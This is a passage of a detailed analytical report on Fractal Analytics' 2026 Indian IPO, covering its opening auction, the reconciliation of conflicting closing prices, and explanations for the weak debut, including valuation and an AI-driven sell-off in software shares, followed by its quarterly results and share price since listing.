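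Suppose buyers will take 80,000 shares at ₹870 but only 50,000 at ₹880, while sellers will sell 60,000 at ₹870 and 90,000 at ₹880. The opening price is ₹870, because 60,000 shares can trade at that price and only 50,000 can trade at ₹880. If two prices allow the same volume, the exchange chooses the one that leaves fewer orders unmatched on one side. If those are also equal, it chooses the price closer to the offer price. Unmatched orders carry over into normal trading, which starts at 10 am.

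The NSE and BSE run separate auctions, which can produce different prices. According to NSE's *FAQ on “Special Pre-Open Session(SPOS)” in Capital Market Segment* (2026), they impose a common price only if the gap is wider than the limit on the share's daily movement. The common price is an average of the two, with more weight given to the exchange with more trading.

### Opening at ₹876 and ₹900

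Fractal opened at ₹876 on the NSE, 2.7% below the offer price of ₹900, and at the offer price on the BSE. Samant's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing* (2026) gives a BSE opening price of ₹873, but this is probably wrong, because The Week's *Fractal Analytics stock ends 7 pc lower in debut trade* (2026), Business Today and Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics is off to a flat start* (2026) all give ₹900.

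Headlines about a "flat" debut relied on the BSE price, which is a much weaker guide than the NSE price. Investors traded 6.82 million Fractal shares on the NSE that day and only 0.42 million on the BSE. In an auction with few orders, a single matched order can set the opening price, and ties go to the price nearest ₹900. SEBI's May paper proposed that an auction should count only if at least five different buyers and five different sellers take part.

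Business Standard reported that the shares fell as low as ₹855.15 on the BSE in early trading and were at ₹878.10 by 10:15 am, close to the NSE price.

The shares' highest price on the NSE that day was ₹897.30, below the offer price. Upstox's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing Highlights* (2026) lists them at ₹880.50 at 10:15 am and ₹861.85 twenty minutes later. They then stayed between about ₹855 and ₹862 in its updates until mid-afternoon. They fell again in the final hour, from ₹860.45 at 2:32 pm to ₹837.70.

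Only a small part of the company was available to trade because the anchor investors and most earlier shareholders were still locked in. The other buyers in the offering held 17.7 million shares, about 10% of the company, and employees may also have sold some from their stock plans. The day's trading volume equaled about 41% of those 17.7 million shares, although some shares may have changed hands more than once.

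### Which closing price is right?

Reports give three closing prices for the NSE.

| Reported close | Fall from ₹900 | Where it appears | What it probably is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹847.15 | 5.9% | Trendlyne; Caproasia's *India AI Company Fractal Analytics India NSE IPO Share Price Decreased -5.9%* (2026) | The official close |
| ₹837.70 | 6.9% | The Week; Upstox | The last trade |
| ₹873.70 | 2.9% | TechCrunch's *Fractal Analytics' muted IPO debut signals persistent AI fears in India* | A misprint for ₹837.70 |

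The official closing price on Indian exchanges is the volume-weighted average price of trades in the last half-hour, according to *Deep Dive*, an unofficial guide to how the exchanges work. When a share is falling at the end of the day, as Fractal was, the last trade is lower than that average.

The next day's figures confirm that ₹847.15 was the official NSE closing price. Trendlyne listed the shares on 17 February at ₹888.25, up ₹41.10, which puts the previous close at ₹847.15. The percentage gains in Entrepreneur India also imply a close of about ₹847 on both exchanges. The official BSE close was ₹847.40. If the NSE had closed almost ₹10 lower, traders could have made an easy profit by buying there and selling on the BSE.

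The last trade was at ₹837.70, 6.9% below the ₹900 offer price. TechCrunch reported a 7% fall but gave the price as ₹873.70, apparently by swapping two digits. A fall to that price would have been only 2.9%. Upstox gave the correct price, but its headline said the shares were "over 4% lower" because it measured the fall from the ₹876 opening price.

At the official close, a retail investor with one lot was down about ₹846 on an outlay of ₹14,400. Together, the buyers who had paid ₹900 a share had paper losses of about ₹165 crore. Employees, who had paid ₹815, had a paper gain of ₹32 a share. The closing price was also below ₹857, the bottom of the price band, so buyers would have had a small loss even at that price.

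### Compared with other debuts

Fractal's shares fell on 16 February even though the Nifty and the BSE's main index, the Sensex, each rose by about 0.8%. Fractal did nearly seven percentage points worse than the market.

In the three years before the offering, Fractal's four banks handled 88 public offerings, and only 17 of those (19%) closed below the offer price on their first day, as Fractal's shares did. The proportion was similar for offerings that Kotak Mahindra Capital handled without the other three (5 of 21), those that Axis Capital handled without the other three (7 of 35), and those that two or more of the four handled together (5 of 32).

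However, a three-year average may make the market look better than it was when Fractal listed. Companies raised a record ₹190,000 crore through Indian IPOs in FY26, but investors became choosier about valuation and earnings, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton Bharat in Business Today's *India IPO market maturing; investors seek profits & fair valuations* (2026). Fractal, priced at 71 times its earnings, was likely to suffer more than most from that change.

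Aye Finance, a lender to small businesses, listed the same morning. Particle News' *Fractal Analytics slumps on debut as Aye Finance lists flat* reports that investors had bid for only about 97% of Aye's shares, yet the stock opened at its offer price of ₹129 on both exchanges. Fractal had drawn bids for more than two and a half times the shares on offer, by the usual count, but opened below its offer price on the exchange where nearly all the trading took place.

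## Did Indian investors misunderstand AI, as the chief executive said?

Srikanth Velamakanni, Fractal's group chief executive, explained the lower valuation before investors could bid. "Investors don't understand complexity. They don't like complexity," he said in *AI story not well understood in Indian mkt*, an interview in the newspaper Mint on 5 February (Bhattacharya and Shah, 2026). He saw "a huge need to just educate the market on AI" because there were few AI stocks.

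He put it more mildly to Reuters that week. Advisers had urged Fractal to "leave money on the table" because AI was a new category for investors, according to a Reuters report carried by DealStreetAsia. That means selling shares for less than buyers would pay, so that they can expect a gain once trading starts.

Velamakanni told Mint that investors did not understand what they were looking at. But his remark to Reuters is compatible with investors having understood their position well, since anyone who finds a company hard to judge has good reason to ask for a discount.

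### The lower price and the smaller offering

Reuters linked the advice to the smaller size of the offering, but selling fewer shares does not give buyers a bargain the way a lower price does. Kapoor connects the advice to the price, quoting Velamakanni as saying that bankers and "top fund managers" had told the company to "leave a lot of money on the table for making it attractive". Iyer's *Fractal IPO*, an article on the same website, attributes the smaller size to existing investors wanting to keep their shares for longer.

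The website may use AI-generated text, but Reuters independently reported the phrase about money on the table, so the reason given for the lower price is fairly reliable. The reason given for the smaller offering is less reliable, although it fits TPG's decision to keep most of the shares it had planned to sell.

Both articles also describe ₹1,110 as the earlier top of the price band, but that is the adjusted price from the private sale of July 2025. Velamakanni was therefore probably explaining the 19% drop from that price.

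The fund managers who recommended a lower price also stood to gain from one, because funds like theirs are the main buyers in such offerings. Their advice shows what they were willing to pay, but it is poor evidence that they or anyone else misunderstood the company.

### The case for his view

Indian investors did have little practice valuing companies like Fractal. India had dozens of technology offerings in the 18 months to December 2025, but most were by consumer-facing companies, according to the Inc42 column on QOSHE. Kotak Neo said Indians who wanted to invest in AI mostly had to look overseas, and named Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those companies are of little use as benchmarks for valuing a Mumbai firm that builds forecasting systems for food manufacturers.

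Fractal is also hard to classify. It sells its staff's time and some software, gives away AI models, and owns almost a third of Qure.ai, a loss-making medical company. Finshots' *The Fractal Analytics IPO*, written for ordinary investors, acknowledged that the term "enterprise AI" might sound like "tech jargon" and explained it by describing the clients' problems. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks that ran the offering, later called Fractal a "challenger" in technology services, according to the Reuters items on Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics* page. Velamakanni calls it a pure-play AI company. Which label an investor chooses could easily change the price by half.

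Some material for small investors misread the company. Rachana Ranade's *Fractal Analytics Limited IPO*, from an investment-education website, calculates that pre-tax profit shrank by almost 13% a year between FY23 and FY25, and takes this as a sign of rising costs. But the FY23 figure includes a one-off gain on Qure.ai. Without that gain, Fractal went from a loss to a profit over those two years. Readers who relied on the website would have thought a recovering business was in decline. This was an accounting mistake, though, and knowing more about AI would not have prevented it.

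At least one broker, PL Capital, thought the market had undervalued the shares. It began covering Fractal the day after the listing, advised clients to buy, and set a target of ₹1,260, about 49% above the previous close. It called the valuation "inexpensive" and expected revenue to grow faster than the workforce. Its disagreement with other investors was about future profit margins and did not depend on their being ignorant of AI.

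### The sell-off in software shares

Investors may instead have understood AI well enough to fear it. On 30 January 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an agent that works through a user's files and completes office tasks with little supervision. There were eleven, according to HDFC Sky's *Anthropic's New AI Tool Sparks Global Tech Sell-Off*, each made for a type of professional work. The legal plug-in reviews contracts and flags compliance risks. Others cover sales, marketing and Fractal's own field, data analysis.

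Shares in American and European software and data companies fell first. Indian shares followed on Wednesday, 4 February, when the Nifty IT index of ten large technology companies fell about 6%, its steepest drop since March 2020. Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services each lost about 7%, according to Mudgill (2026) in *Anthropic AI tool*. Coforge and Persistent Systems, two of the companies Everest Group had compared with Fractal, were down more than 7% at midday, according to Outlook Business' *SaaSpocalypse Explained*.

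Indian technology companies seemed especially exposed because many charge for the time of large teams. On the day of the fall, *Anthropic’s AI plug-ins shake India’s staffing-intensive IT sector; stocks dive 6%* (Kumar M and Tandon, 2026) quoted Ambrish Shah, an analyst at Systematix Group, who said that clients who used Claude for coding might need fewer outside staff, "squeezing billable hours and margins". Shah was talking about IT companies in general, but most of Fractal's revenue also depends on people's time.

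The index had a second large fall on Thursday, 12 February, losing 5.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *AI 'SaaSpocalypse' Wipes ₹1.6 Lakh Crore* (2026), which attributes the fall partly to strong American employment figures that reduced hopes of an interest-rate cut. Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) puts the sector's total loss since 4 February at ₹4.6 trillion, or about $50 billion.

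The order of events shows what the sell-off could have affected:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Press reports say Fractal has cut the offering to about ₹2,800 crore |
| 30 January | Anthropic releases the plug-ins |
| 3 February | Fractal advertises the price band |
| 4 February | Indian technology shares fall by about 6% |
| 6 February | Anchor investors buy at ₹900 |
| 9 to 11 February | The public bids |
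| 12 February | Indian technology shares fall by a further 5.5% |
| 16 February | Fractal's shares start trading and close 5.9% below the offer price |

The plug-ins cannot explain the smaller offering, because Anthropic released them two days after Shivalkar (2026) reported the cut in *Fractal Analytics Cuts IPO Size To ₹2,800 Crore*. They are also unlikely to explain the lower price, since Fractal published the price band the day before Indian shares fell and must have set it even earlier.

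An older, more general worry could have influenced both decisions. The Nifty IT index had already lost 12.6% in 2025, according to Infinity Compliance's *Nifty IT slides to four-month low* (2026). During trading on 12 February it was down 11.4% for 2026, nearly all of it from the falls of 4 and 12 February. Fractal and its banks therefore set the price when the market for technology shares was already weak, but before the panic.

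The sell-off could still have discouraged bidders, and some analysts thought it had. Vipul Bhowar of Waterfield Advisors told Reuters that the offering had unfortunately come amid "a lot of concern" about the effect of AI tools on data analytics and software businesses. On the day of the listing, Shivani Nyati of Swastika Investmart attributed the weak start to the high valuation and the volatility of technology shares worldwide.

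The fall on 12 February came after bidding had closed, so it could not have affected the bids, but it may well explain the first day of trading. A 5.5% fall from ₹900 gives about ₹850, and Fractal closed at ₹847.15. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the index's moves on 13 and 16 February. Still, investors could have thought ₹900 was fair on the 11th and ₹850 was fair on the 16th without changing their opinion of Fractal relative to its sector.

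The same calculation gives Velamakanni some support. If Fractal had matched the sector's falls on both 4 and 12 February, a share priced at ₹900 on 3 February would have been worth about ₹800 by the listing, but it closed well above that. Fractal may have set the price at a small discount, which the market's fall then wiped out.

### Was it simply too expensive?

Complaints about the price were more common than complaints about AI. Two analysts told Reuters that investors lacked "valuation comfort", and several brokers had written that the price was high for Fractal's profit and growth. Entrepreneur India also attributed the weak opening to hesitation over the valuation.

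Investors could also compare Fractal with LatentView, which was more expensive relative to sales. Indian investors were therefore evidently willing to pay a high price for a complicated analytics business if it kept more of its revenue as profit.

There were hardly any bids at the bottom of the price band, but the band was so narrow that this is only weak evidence that price wasn't the main objection. An investor who thought the shares were worth ₹600 would not have bid even the minimum of ₹857.

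A better objection is that Indian investors had recently bought other expensive shares. Lenskart, which sells glasses online and in shops, offered $821 million of stock in the autumn of 2025. The offering sold out in less than five hours, and retail buyers fully subscribed their portion. DSP Asset Managers, one of its anchor investors, publicly conceded that the deal was "expensive", according to Bloomberg's *Lenskart IPO Price Sparks Concern Over Indian Startup Valuations* (2025). The high price did not keep small investors away from a business whose shops they knew. This is probably the best evidence for Velamakanni's view that unfamiliarity hurt Fractal.

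However, investors had become harder to please by February. Shadowfax Technologies, a delivery company with an easily understood business, also struggled on its debut in early 2026. In March, Reuters cited Fractal and Shadowfax as signs of weaker sentiment. Dharmesh Kant, head of equity research at Cholamandalam Securities, told Reuters that investors would still back a good company with "the right valuations".

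### Who was willing to buy

In the public bidding, Indian mutual funds received more than three times as many shares as foreign investors, so they must have bid for far more. If ignorance of AI had held Indian investors back, foreigners with more experience of AI companies should have been keener than Indian investors. EnterpriseAM reported that Gulf investors were absent, which also suggests that ignorance was not the problem, since they could buy AI companies elsewhere.

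The anchor investors do not seem to have been confused or frightened. According to Outlook Money's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing Today*, they included 11 Indian mutual fund companies, which bought through 22 funds. SBI Small Cap Fund spent ₹105 crore and LIC spent ₹100 crore. The anchor investors paid the maximum price two days after the worst day for Indian technology shares in almost six years. Some may have felt committed by earlier conversations with the banks, but they were not obliged to buy.

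Small investors and wealthy individuals were less eager. That fits Velamakanni's explanation, since they have less time and training to study a complicated company, but it fits the other two equally well. Small investors could read the brokers' warnings about the price, and anyone who followed the news on 4 February knew that AI had just hurt technology shares.

### AI companies in Hong Kong

Investors responded very differently to three Chinese AI companies that went public in Hong Kong in early January 2026. Shares in Biren, which designs AI chips, rose 76% on their debut (Cha and Li, 2026, *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong*). Shares in Zhipu, which builds large language models, the technology behind chatbots, rose 13% on 8 January. Shares in MiniMax, another model developer, doubled the next day.

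Demand was very high before Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong. Retail investors bid for 1,159 times as many Zhipu shares as were first set aside for them, although the company had lost 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) in six months (Caixin Global, *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut*, 2026). Roughly 420,000 people bid for MiniMax shares (Caixin Global, *MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds*, 2026). Fractal had about 126,000 retail buyers, although India is far larger than Hong Kong.

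The retail multiples exaggerate the contrast, because Hong Kong offerings initially reserve only a small portion of shares for the public and many bidders there borrow to apply. Institutional demand is easier to compare. Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value* reports that institutions bid for 37 times the shares reserved for them at MiniMax, while at Fractal they bid for a little over four times their portion.

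The valuations differed even more. MiniMax was worth $9.2 billion at its opening price and had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). That valuation was about 130 times its annualized revenue. Fractal, which was profitable, sold its shares at about five times revenue.

These listings count against Velamakanni's argument that investors wanted a discount because AI was new to them. Zhipu was the first major Chinese generative-AI start-up to go public (China Daily, 2026), so Hong Kong had no local precedent for it either. Novelty seems to have attracted buyers there. The price explanation also needs some qualification, because investors who pay 130 times revenue for a loss-making company are not applying strict standards of value.

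Fear of AI explains the difference more easily. Zhipu and MiniMax make the models and Biren makes chips to run them, so all three stand to gain if AI takes over office work. In February, investors saw Fractal as closer to the companies that might lose that work, even though it called itself an AI company. They may have been wrong, but they could make that distinction without misunderstanding AI.

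The comparison has two weaknesses. All three Chinese companies listed before Anthropic released its plug-ins, and they might have done worse if they had listed a month later. Chinese AI companies also appealed to investors as national rivals to the American labs, and Fractal did not.

American investors have had many AI stocks to study, and they do not value them all highly. Iyer puts Palantir at about 343 times earnings in February 2026, while the loss-making C3.ai was worth about $1.54 billion, slightly less than Fractal. Investors who know AI companies well might therefore have valued Fractal much higher, or lower.

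### What Velamakanni has said since

Velamakanni did not repeat the complaint about complexity in his opening remarks on the company's first two results calls. On the first call, in March, he said investors expected Fractal to "expand our net income and our EBITDA margins" (Fractal Analytics, *Fractal Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). That expectation is much closer to the brokers' objection than to the explanation he had given a month earlier.

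He also said on the call that revenue had grown by about 30% a year for ten years and that he expected growth to accelerate. Growth in the latest quarter was slower. Revenue rose 21% from a year earlier, but only 14% at constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates. Investors had good reason to price the shares on recent growth rather than the ten-year record.

The questions on the call were well informed. Manish Adukia of Goldman Sachs, another of the offering's banks, asked why Fractal, whose gross margin was far higher than those of India's listed services companies, had a lower adjusted EBITDA margin than some of them. An investor can ask that without knowing how a language model works, and the answer greatly affects what the shares are worth.

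By May, Velamakanni was answering the fear of AI directly. He estimated that the world needs 1,000 times as much software as it has and that AI will cut the effort of building it by about 90%, which would still leave 100 times as much work. "The pie does not shrink," he said on a call (Fractal Analytics, 2026). His conclusion depends on the 1,000 figure, for which he gave no source.

In his shareholder letter of November 2026, he continued the education he had called for in February. *Why Is Fractal’s Founder Betting on Cheaper AI?* (Ruchica S, 2026) describes two of the letter's analogies. Indians used far more mobile data once it became cheap, and he expects businesses to do the same with AI. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rearranged the machinery, and he thinks companies that buy AI will likewise need help to reorganise their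 work. He writes as if shareholders understand what AI can do but doubt that Fractal will be paid for it.

### How far the evidence separates the explanations

Velamakanni's claim to Mint is the weakest explanation. Indian funds were the offering's largest buyers, foreign investors were no keener, and the most common objections concerned profit and growth. His remark to Reuters is more plausible. Lenskart's success suggests that familiarity helps in India, and investors may well have wanted a discount for a type of company they had not seen before. But they would have bid the same way if they had simply found the shares too expensive, so the bids don't show which reason was behind them.

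Concern about the valuation probably did more than the Indian sell-off to bring the offer price down to ₹900, because Fractal set the price band before the sell-off. The sell-off probably did more to push the shares below ₹900 on their first day of trading. Either could by itself explain the weak retail bidding in between.

The two are also hard to separate in principle. A price of 71 times earnings is reasonable only if profit grows for many years. An investor who fears that AI will replace Fractal's staff expects less growth and so would call the shares expensive, which a broker would record as an objection to the price. In private conversations with the banks in January, fund managers presumably gave reasons along with the prices they would accept. Those reasons could show which worry came first, but neither Fractal nor its banks have published them.

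## How have the company's results and share price developed since the listing?

Fractal has reported four quarters of results since it listed, the first of which ended before the offering. Revenue in rupees was 17% to 21% higher than a year earlier in every quarter. Much of that growth came from a weaker rupee, and growth at constant currency slowed from 14% to about 10%. The shares were 12% above the offer price in early June and about 10% below it in August.

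The table starts with the quarterly results that Fractal (2026) announced in March, its first as a listed company. Amounts are in ₹ crore, and growth is from the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth in rupees | Constant-currency growth | Net profit | Net profit a year earlier | Adjusted EBITDA margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 854.4 | 21% | 14% | 100.1 | 92 | 17.8% |
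| January to March 2026 | 886.3 | 17% | 10% | 115.8 | 55.5 | 22.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 912.5 | 20% | 9% | 72.3 | 37.7 | 16.8% |
| July to September 2026 | 956.5 | 19.8% | 10.3% | 79.2 | 33.2 | – |

For the year to March 2026, Fractal (2026) reported revenue of ₹3,299.7 crore, up 19%, and net profit of ₹286.8 crore, up 30%. Auditors check the annual accounts in full but give the quarterly ones only a "limited review", in which they mainly question managers and test whether the figures make sense. Fractal's *Outcome of Board Meeting* (2026) records such a review for the December quarter.

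### The latest quarter

Fractal's quarterly revenue passed $100 million for the first time in July to September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026). Net profit rose 139% from a year earlier, increasing from 4.2% to 8.3% of revenue. The year-earlier quarter was weak because Fractal's share of the losses at Qure.ai, the medical-scan company, had reduced its profit by about ₹23 crore. Compared with April to June 2026, profit rose 9.5%.

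The table has no adjusted EBITDA margin for this quarter because Fractal (2026) put a different measure in its headline, a 71% rise in EBITDA. That figure is probably for ordinary EBITDA, before Fractal's adjustments. If adjusted EBITDA had risen 71% from about ₹119.5 crore a year earlier, it would have reached ₹204 crore, some ₹50 crore more than in April to June, yet net profit rose by only ₹7 crore between those two quarters.

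Operating cash flow has not risen with profit. Makhana Mornings' *Fractal’s growth story looks different through currency and cash* (2026) reports that operations brought in ₹79.3 crore in the quarter but used ₹23.7 crore over the six months from April. They had used ₹21.4 crore in the same months of 2025, when profit was less than half as large. Fractal pays annual bonuses between April and June, so it normally collects most of its cash in the second half of the fiscal year. All of last year's ₹409 crore of operating cash came in that half.

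Gross margin fell in the latest quarter. In its shareholder letter, Fractal attributes this partly to spending on AI engineers, as Makhana Mornings notes.

Fractal's products, including the agent platform Cogentiq, were generating annualised revenue of ₹153 crore, up 39% from a year earlier but still only 4% of the company's total. Annualised product revenue had grown by about ₹43 crore and annualised total revenue by about ₹632 crore, so products contributed roughly 7% of the growth.

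### How a weaker rupee adds to growth

Business Standard gives the quarter's constant-currency growth as 10%, and Makhana Mornings gives a more exact 10.3%. The 19.8% figure is higher because Fractal's clients mostly pay in dollars and other foreign currencies, while its accounts are in rupees.

Suppose an American client pays $1 million in one quarter, when a dollar is worth ₹87, and $1.103 million in the same quarter a year later, when a dollar is worth ₹94.5. Fractal records ₹8.70 crore the first time and ₹10.42 crore the second, a rise of 19.8%. To calculate constant-currency growth, it converts both payments at the same rate. At ₹87 to the dollar, the second is worth ₹9.60 crore, 10.3% more than the first.

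The exchange rates in this example are illustrative but realistic. Fractal's two growth figures imply that foreign currencies cost about 8.6% more in rupees than a year earlier, averaged over all its revenue. Fractal converted its April to June revenue to $97 million, which implies a rate of about ₹94 to the dollar.

Indian shareholders benefit from the extra rupees, but these came from the currency's fall rather than from selling more work, and Fractal would lose them if the rupee recovered.

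The slowdown is clearer in the quarter-on-quarter figures. At constant currency, revenue grew by 5% in October to December and by 1.1% in January to March, then shrank by 0.4% in April to June. Velamakanni conceded in July that the company had "underachieved", according to the call transcript from Fractal (2026). Dollar revenue then grew by about 3% or more in July to September.

### What lifted the margins

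The weaker rupee also raises profit margins, because Fractal pays many of its staff in rupees. Gross margin rose by 0.3 percentage points to 45.7% in April to June. Ashwath Bhat, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July that the rupee had added 2.7 points, while pay rises had taken away about 0.75 and extra hiring 1.7. Without the weaker rupee, gross margin would have fallen by about 2.4 points. In January to March it would have fallen by 1.7 points instead of rising by 0.5.

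Margins also benefited from a later annual pay rise, which Fractal normally gives on 1 April but delayed until 1 June in 2026. Bhat said the one month of higher pay cost 1.2 to 1.3 points of margin for the quarter. With the rise on its usual date, the adjusted EBITDA margin would have been roughly 14.3% instead of 16.8%, slightly below the 15% of a year earlier. July to September included three months of higher pay, so its profit growth is a fairer measure of progress.

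The 22.1% margin in January to March was also unusually high because a British government grant and an adjustment to staff bonuses added 1.5 points. Bhat warned in May that these benefits might not recur, according to Fractal Analytics. Without them, the margin would have been 20.6%, compared with 20.2% a year earlier.

Fractal spent ₹212 crore on research and development in the year to March 2026, but charged only ₹134 crore of that against the year's profit. Companies may record part of the cost of developing software as an asset and charge it against profit over later years.

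The July results call was Bhat's last. He was leaving for personal reasons after five and a half years, and Fractal had not yet named a successor.

### The ₹1,001 million profit in October to December

Fractal announced an unadjusted net income of ₹100.1 crore (₹1,001 million) for October to December 2025. This was higher than the ₹79.2 crore of the latest quarter because of tax.

Kotak Neo's *Fractal Analytics' Q4 FY 2025-26 Quarterly Results* shows a profit before tax of ₹83.4 crore and a tax charge of minus ₹35.3 crore, which added to the profit. Fractal's American business can set its past losses against future profits to pay less tax. Accounting rules let a company record that saving in advance, as a "deferred tax asset", once it expects to make enough profit to use it. Fractal recorded ₹50 crore this way, more than its ordinary tax for the quarter. Its share of Qure.ai's losses then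 took off about ₹19 crore, leaving a profit of ₹100.1 crore.

Without the deferred tax asset, net profit in the earlier quarter would have been about ₹50 crore, so the latest quarter was considerably better despite its lower reported profit.

Bhat gave a different adjusted figure on the March call. He said profit would have been ₹138 crore, compared with ₹92 crore a year earlier, without the increase in Qure.ai's losses and a fall in other income caused by currency losses, according to Fractal Analytics. That calculation removes two items that reduced profit but keeps the tax gain that increased it. Also excluding the tax gain gives a profit of ₹88 crore, slightly less than the year before.

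Qure.ai has continued to hurt Fractal's results. Velamakanni said in May that Qure.ai would have a much better year and would not add to Fractal's losses. In the next quarter, Fractal's share of Qure.ai's losses was ₹23 crore, ₹1 crore more than a year earlier, although Qure.ai's revenue rose 160%.

Losses have also grown at Fractal Alpha, the small segment due to receive the largest part of the IPO money. It lost ₹14 crore in April to June, up from ₹4.2 crore a year earlier. Bhat said this was largely because Fractal had moved two teams into the segment. But Fractal's *Performance Update* (2026) states that the company restated the earlier year's figures to reflect the move, so the move alone should not have widened the gap. Spending in the segment probably rose as well.

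### Which industries grew

The table gives growth from a year earlier in Fractal.ai, the main segment, measured in rupees.

| Clients' industry | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Share of revenue, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and life sciences | 78% | 82% | 69% | 79% | 23.5% |
| Banking, financial services and insurance | 26% | 42% | 36% | 30% | 13.0% |
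| Consumer goods and retail | 14% | 11% | 19% | 11% | 37.8% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | −2% | −19% | −22% | About −18% (estimate) | 18.0% |

Healthcare has become Fractal's second-largest industry and accounted for more than half of the segment's growth in April to June. Consumer goods, still the largest, barely grew in the latest quarter after adjusting for exchange rates.

Technology, media and telecoms made up almost 30% of the segment's revenue in the year to March 2025, but only 18% by June 2026. Revenue from the industry grew by 6% between the last two quarters. The estimate in the table, based on that growth and the industry's earlier share of revenue, suggests that sales were still almost a fifth lower than a year before.

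Velamakanni gave several reasons for the decline. An Australian telecoms client had moved its work into a joint venture with another supplier. An American business-software company was restructuring and had cut its spending. Fractal has not said which company this was, but Velamakanni described it as smaller than a typical Fractal client, which would fit C3 AI, one of the four large clients Fractal has named. In the January to March quarter, missing data also delayed work for one of the largest American technology companies.

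In May he told investors to expect better from this industry over the next few quarters, but the decline deepened in the first of those quarters. In July he suggested a broader cause, that big technology companies were spending so much on data centres and other AI equipment that they had less for suppliers like Fractal. He also said the company would stop discussing individual clients' problems unless something dramatic happened.

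Fractal points out that the segment would have grown by 37% in April to June without technology, media and telecoms, which shows that the weakness is concentrated in one industry. But the 37% includes the gain from the weaker rupee, and leaving out the worst division would make almost any company look better.

### The largest clients

In the twelve months to March 2026, six clients each paid Fractal more than $20 million. By June there were five, because a technology or telecoms client had dropped below that level. The number paying more than $1 million rose from 53 in March 2025 to 59 a year later, then fell to 58.

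The ten largest clients provided 51.8% of revenue in April to June, down from 55.9% a year earlier. Velamakanni presented this as a reduction in risk, and relying less on a few clients does make a business safer. But some of the change must have come from large clients spending less, which is an undesirable way to reduce that risk.

Net revenue retention, which measures how much existing clients spend compared with a year earlier, was 117% in April to June. Fractal calculates it in rupees, and without the exchange-rate effect existing clients were probably spending only about 6% more, rather than 17%. The measure also leaves out clients who stop buying, whom Bhat listed separately in March as "churn". Churn reduced growth by half a percentage point in October to December.

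Despite the losses, Fractal has won new work. In July Velamakanni said Fractal had just won one of the largest single projects in its history, for a healthcare company. This was probably the contract worth more than $17 million that Fractal announced on 18 August. If the contract runs for three years, it will bring in nearly $6 million a year, or about 1.5% of current revenue.

The way clients pay is also changing. Velamakanni told analysts in July that 42% of revenue came from licences and contracts priced by output or results, and 58% from contracts priced by the work put in. He wants to raise the 42% share to 60%. By his account in May, output- and results-based work has a gross margin five to seven percentage points higher than work billed by time, so the change would raise profit even without faster growth.

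### The India business unit

On 25 August 2026, Fractal (2026) announced a business unit to sell its products to large Indian companies, with Cogentiq as the lead product. Fractal said demand from such companies was increasing.

This was a change of emphasis from a month earlier, when the company's investor presentation listed its target markets as the United States and Canada, Britain, Europe, Australia and the Middle East. India had provided only about 8% of revenue before the offering. In April to June, revenue from markets outside Europe and the Americas, including Asia-Pacific, was 2% lower than a year earlier.

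Leading with products makes sense in India, where companies have less reason to pay the prices Fractal charges Americans for Indian engineers. Fractal has also begun to work with India's public sector. In July it agreed with Mumbai's municipal corporation to test its medical assistant, Vaidya.ai, in several public hospitals, and the city will decide on a wider launch after the trial. The new unit had existed for only five weeks when the latest quarter ended, so it is too early to tell from the September results whether it is working.

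### The shares since February

The table compares the share price with the ₹900 offer price and with Fractal's profit per share over the latest four quarters it had reported at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with ₹900 | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, February | ₹900 | – | 71 |
| 16 February, first close | ₹847.15 | −5.9% | 67 |
| 5 June | ₹1,004.90 | +11.7% | 60 |
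| 10 August | About ₹806 | −10% | 43 |

The ratios use the 172 million shares that existed after the offering, and from June onwards they include the December quarter's tax gain. The year's high and low may both lie between these dates.

Fractal's shares did well in the spring. They opened nearly 4% higher after the January to March results, according to Kotak Neo's *Fractal Analytics Q4* (2026). Anchor investors had been free to sell half of their shares since March, and could sell the rest from 13 May, the day after Fractal discussed the results with analysts. Stock Analysis' *Fractal Analytics Earnings Call Transcripts* records a close of ₹1,004.90 on 5 June, down from ₹1,026 the day before. Despite any selling by the anchors, the price was above what they had paid.

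By 10 August the price had fallen by about a fifth. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Fractal Analytics Share Price* (2026) reports that Kotak Institutional Equities had set a target of ₹1,000, 24% above that day's close, which implies a close of about ₹806.

The shares may have fallen partly because the results of 23 July showed a slight drop in revenue from the previous quarter at constant currency. The six-month lock-up on most pre-offering shareholders was also about to end. TPG and Apax had kept about 60 million shares between them after the offering, 35% of the company, and investors often sell before so many shares can reach the market. General weakness in technology shares could also have contributed.

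TPG had less reason to sell than would appear from the share price in rupees. If its $360 million investment in 2022 bought its whole stake, it paid about $8.30 a share. At ₹806 and roughly ₹94 to the dollar, a share was worth about $8.60, so TPG had gained almost nothing in dollars in four and a half years.

Analysts were divided in their targets, which are estimates of what a share will be worth, usually in a year's time. Kotak Institutional Equities was the fourth of eight to set a target of ₹1,000 or more, and the other four expected less than the shares had fetched in June. Kotak Institutional Equities belongs to the same group as Kotak Mahindra Capital, one of the banks that sold the offering.

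On the morning of 4 November, the day after Fractal's board approved the September results, its shares were trading about 13% higher, according to Moneycontrol Hindi. A 13% rise from the August price would have brought them to about ₹910, but the price could have moved in the almost three months between, so it is not clear from this rise alone that the shares were back above the offer price.

Fractal earned ₹367 crore in the four quarters to September 2026. The ₹900 offer price is about 42 times those earnings, or 49 times without the December tax gain, compared with the 71 times that investors in the offering paid. The brokers objected to the price in February mainly because they thought Fractal earned too little to justify it. That objection is now weaker, even though constant-currency growth has slowed.

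## Does better AI help Fractal's business or replace it?

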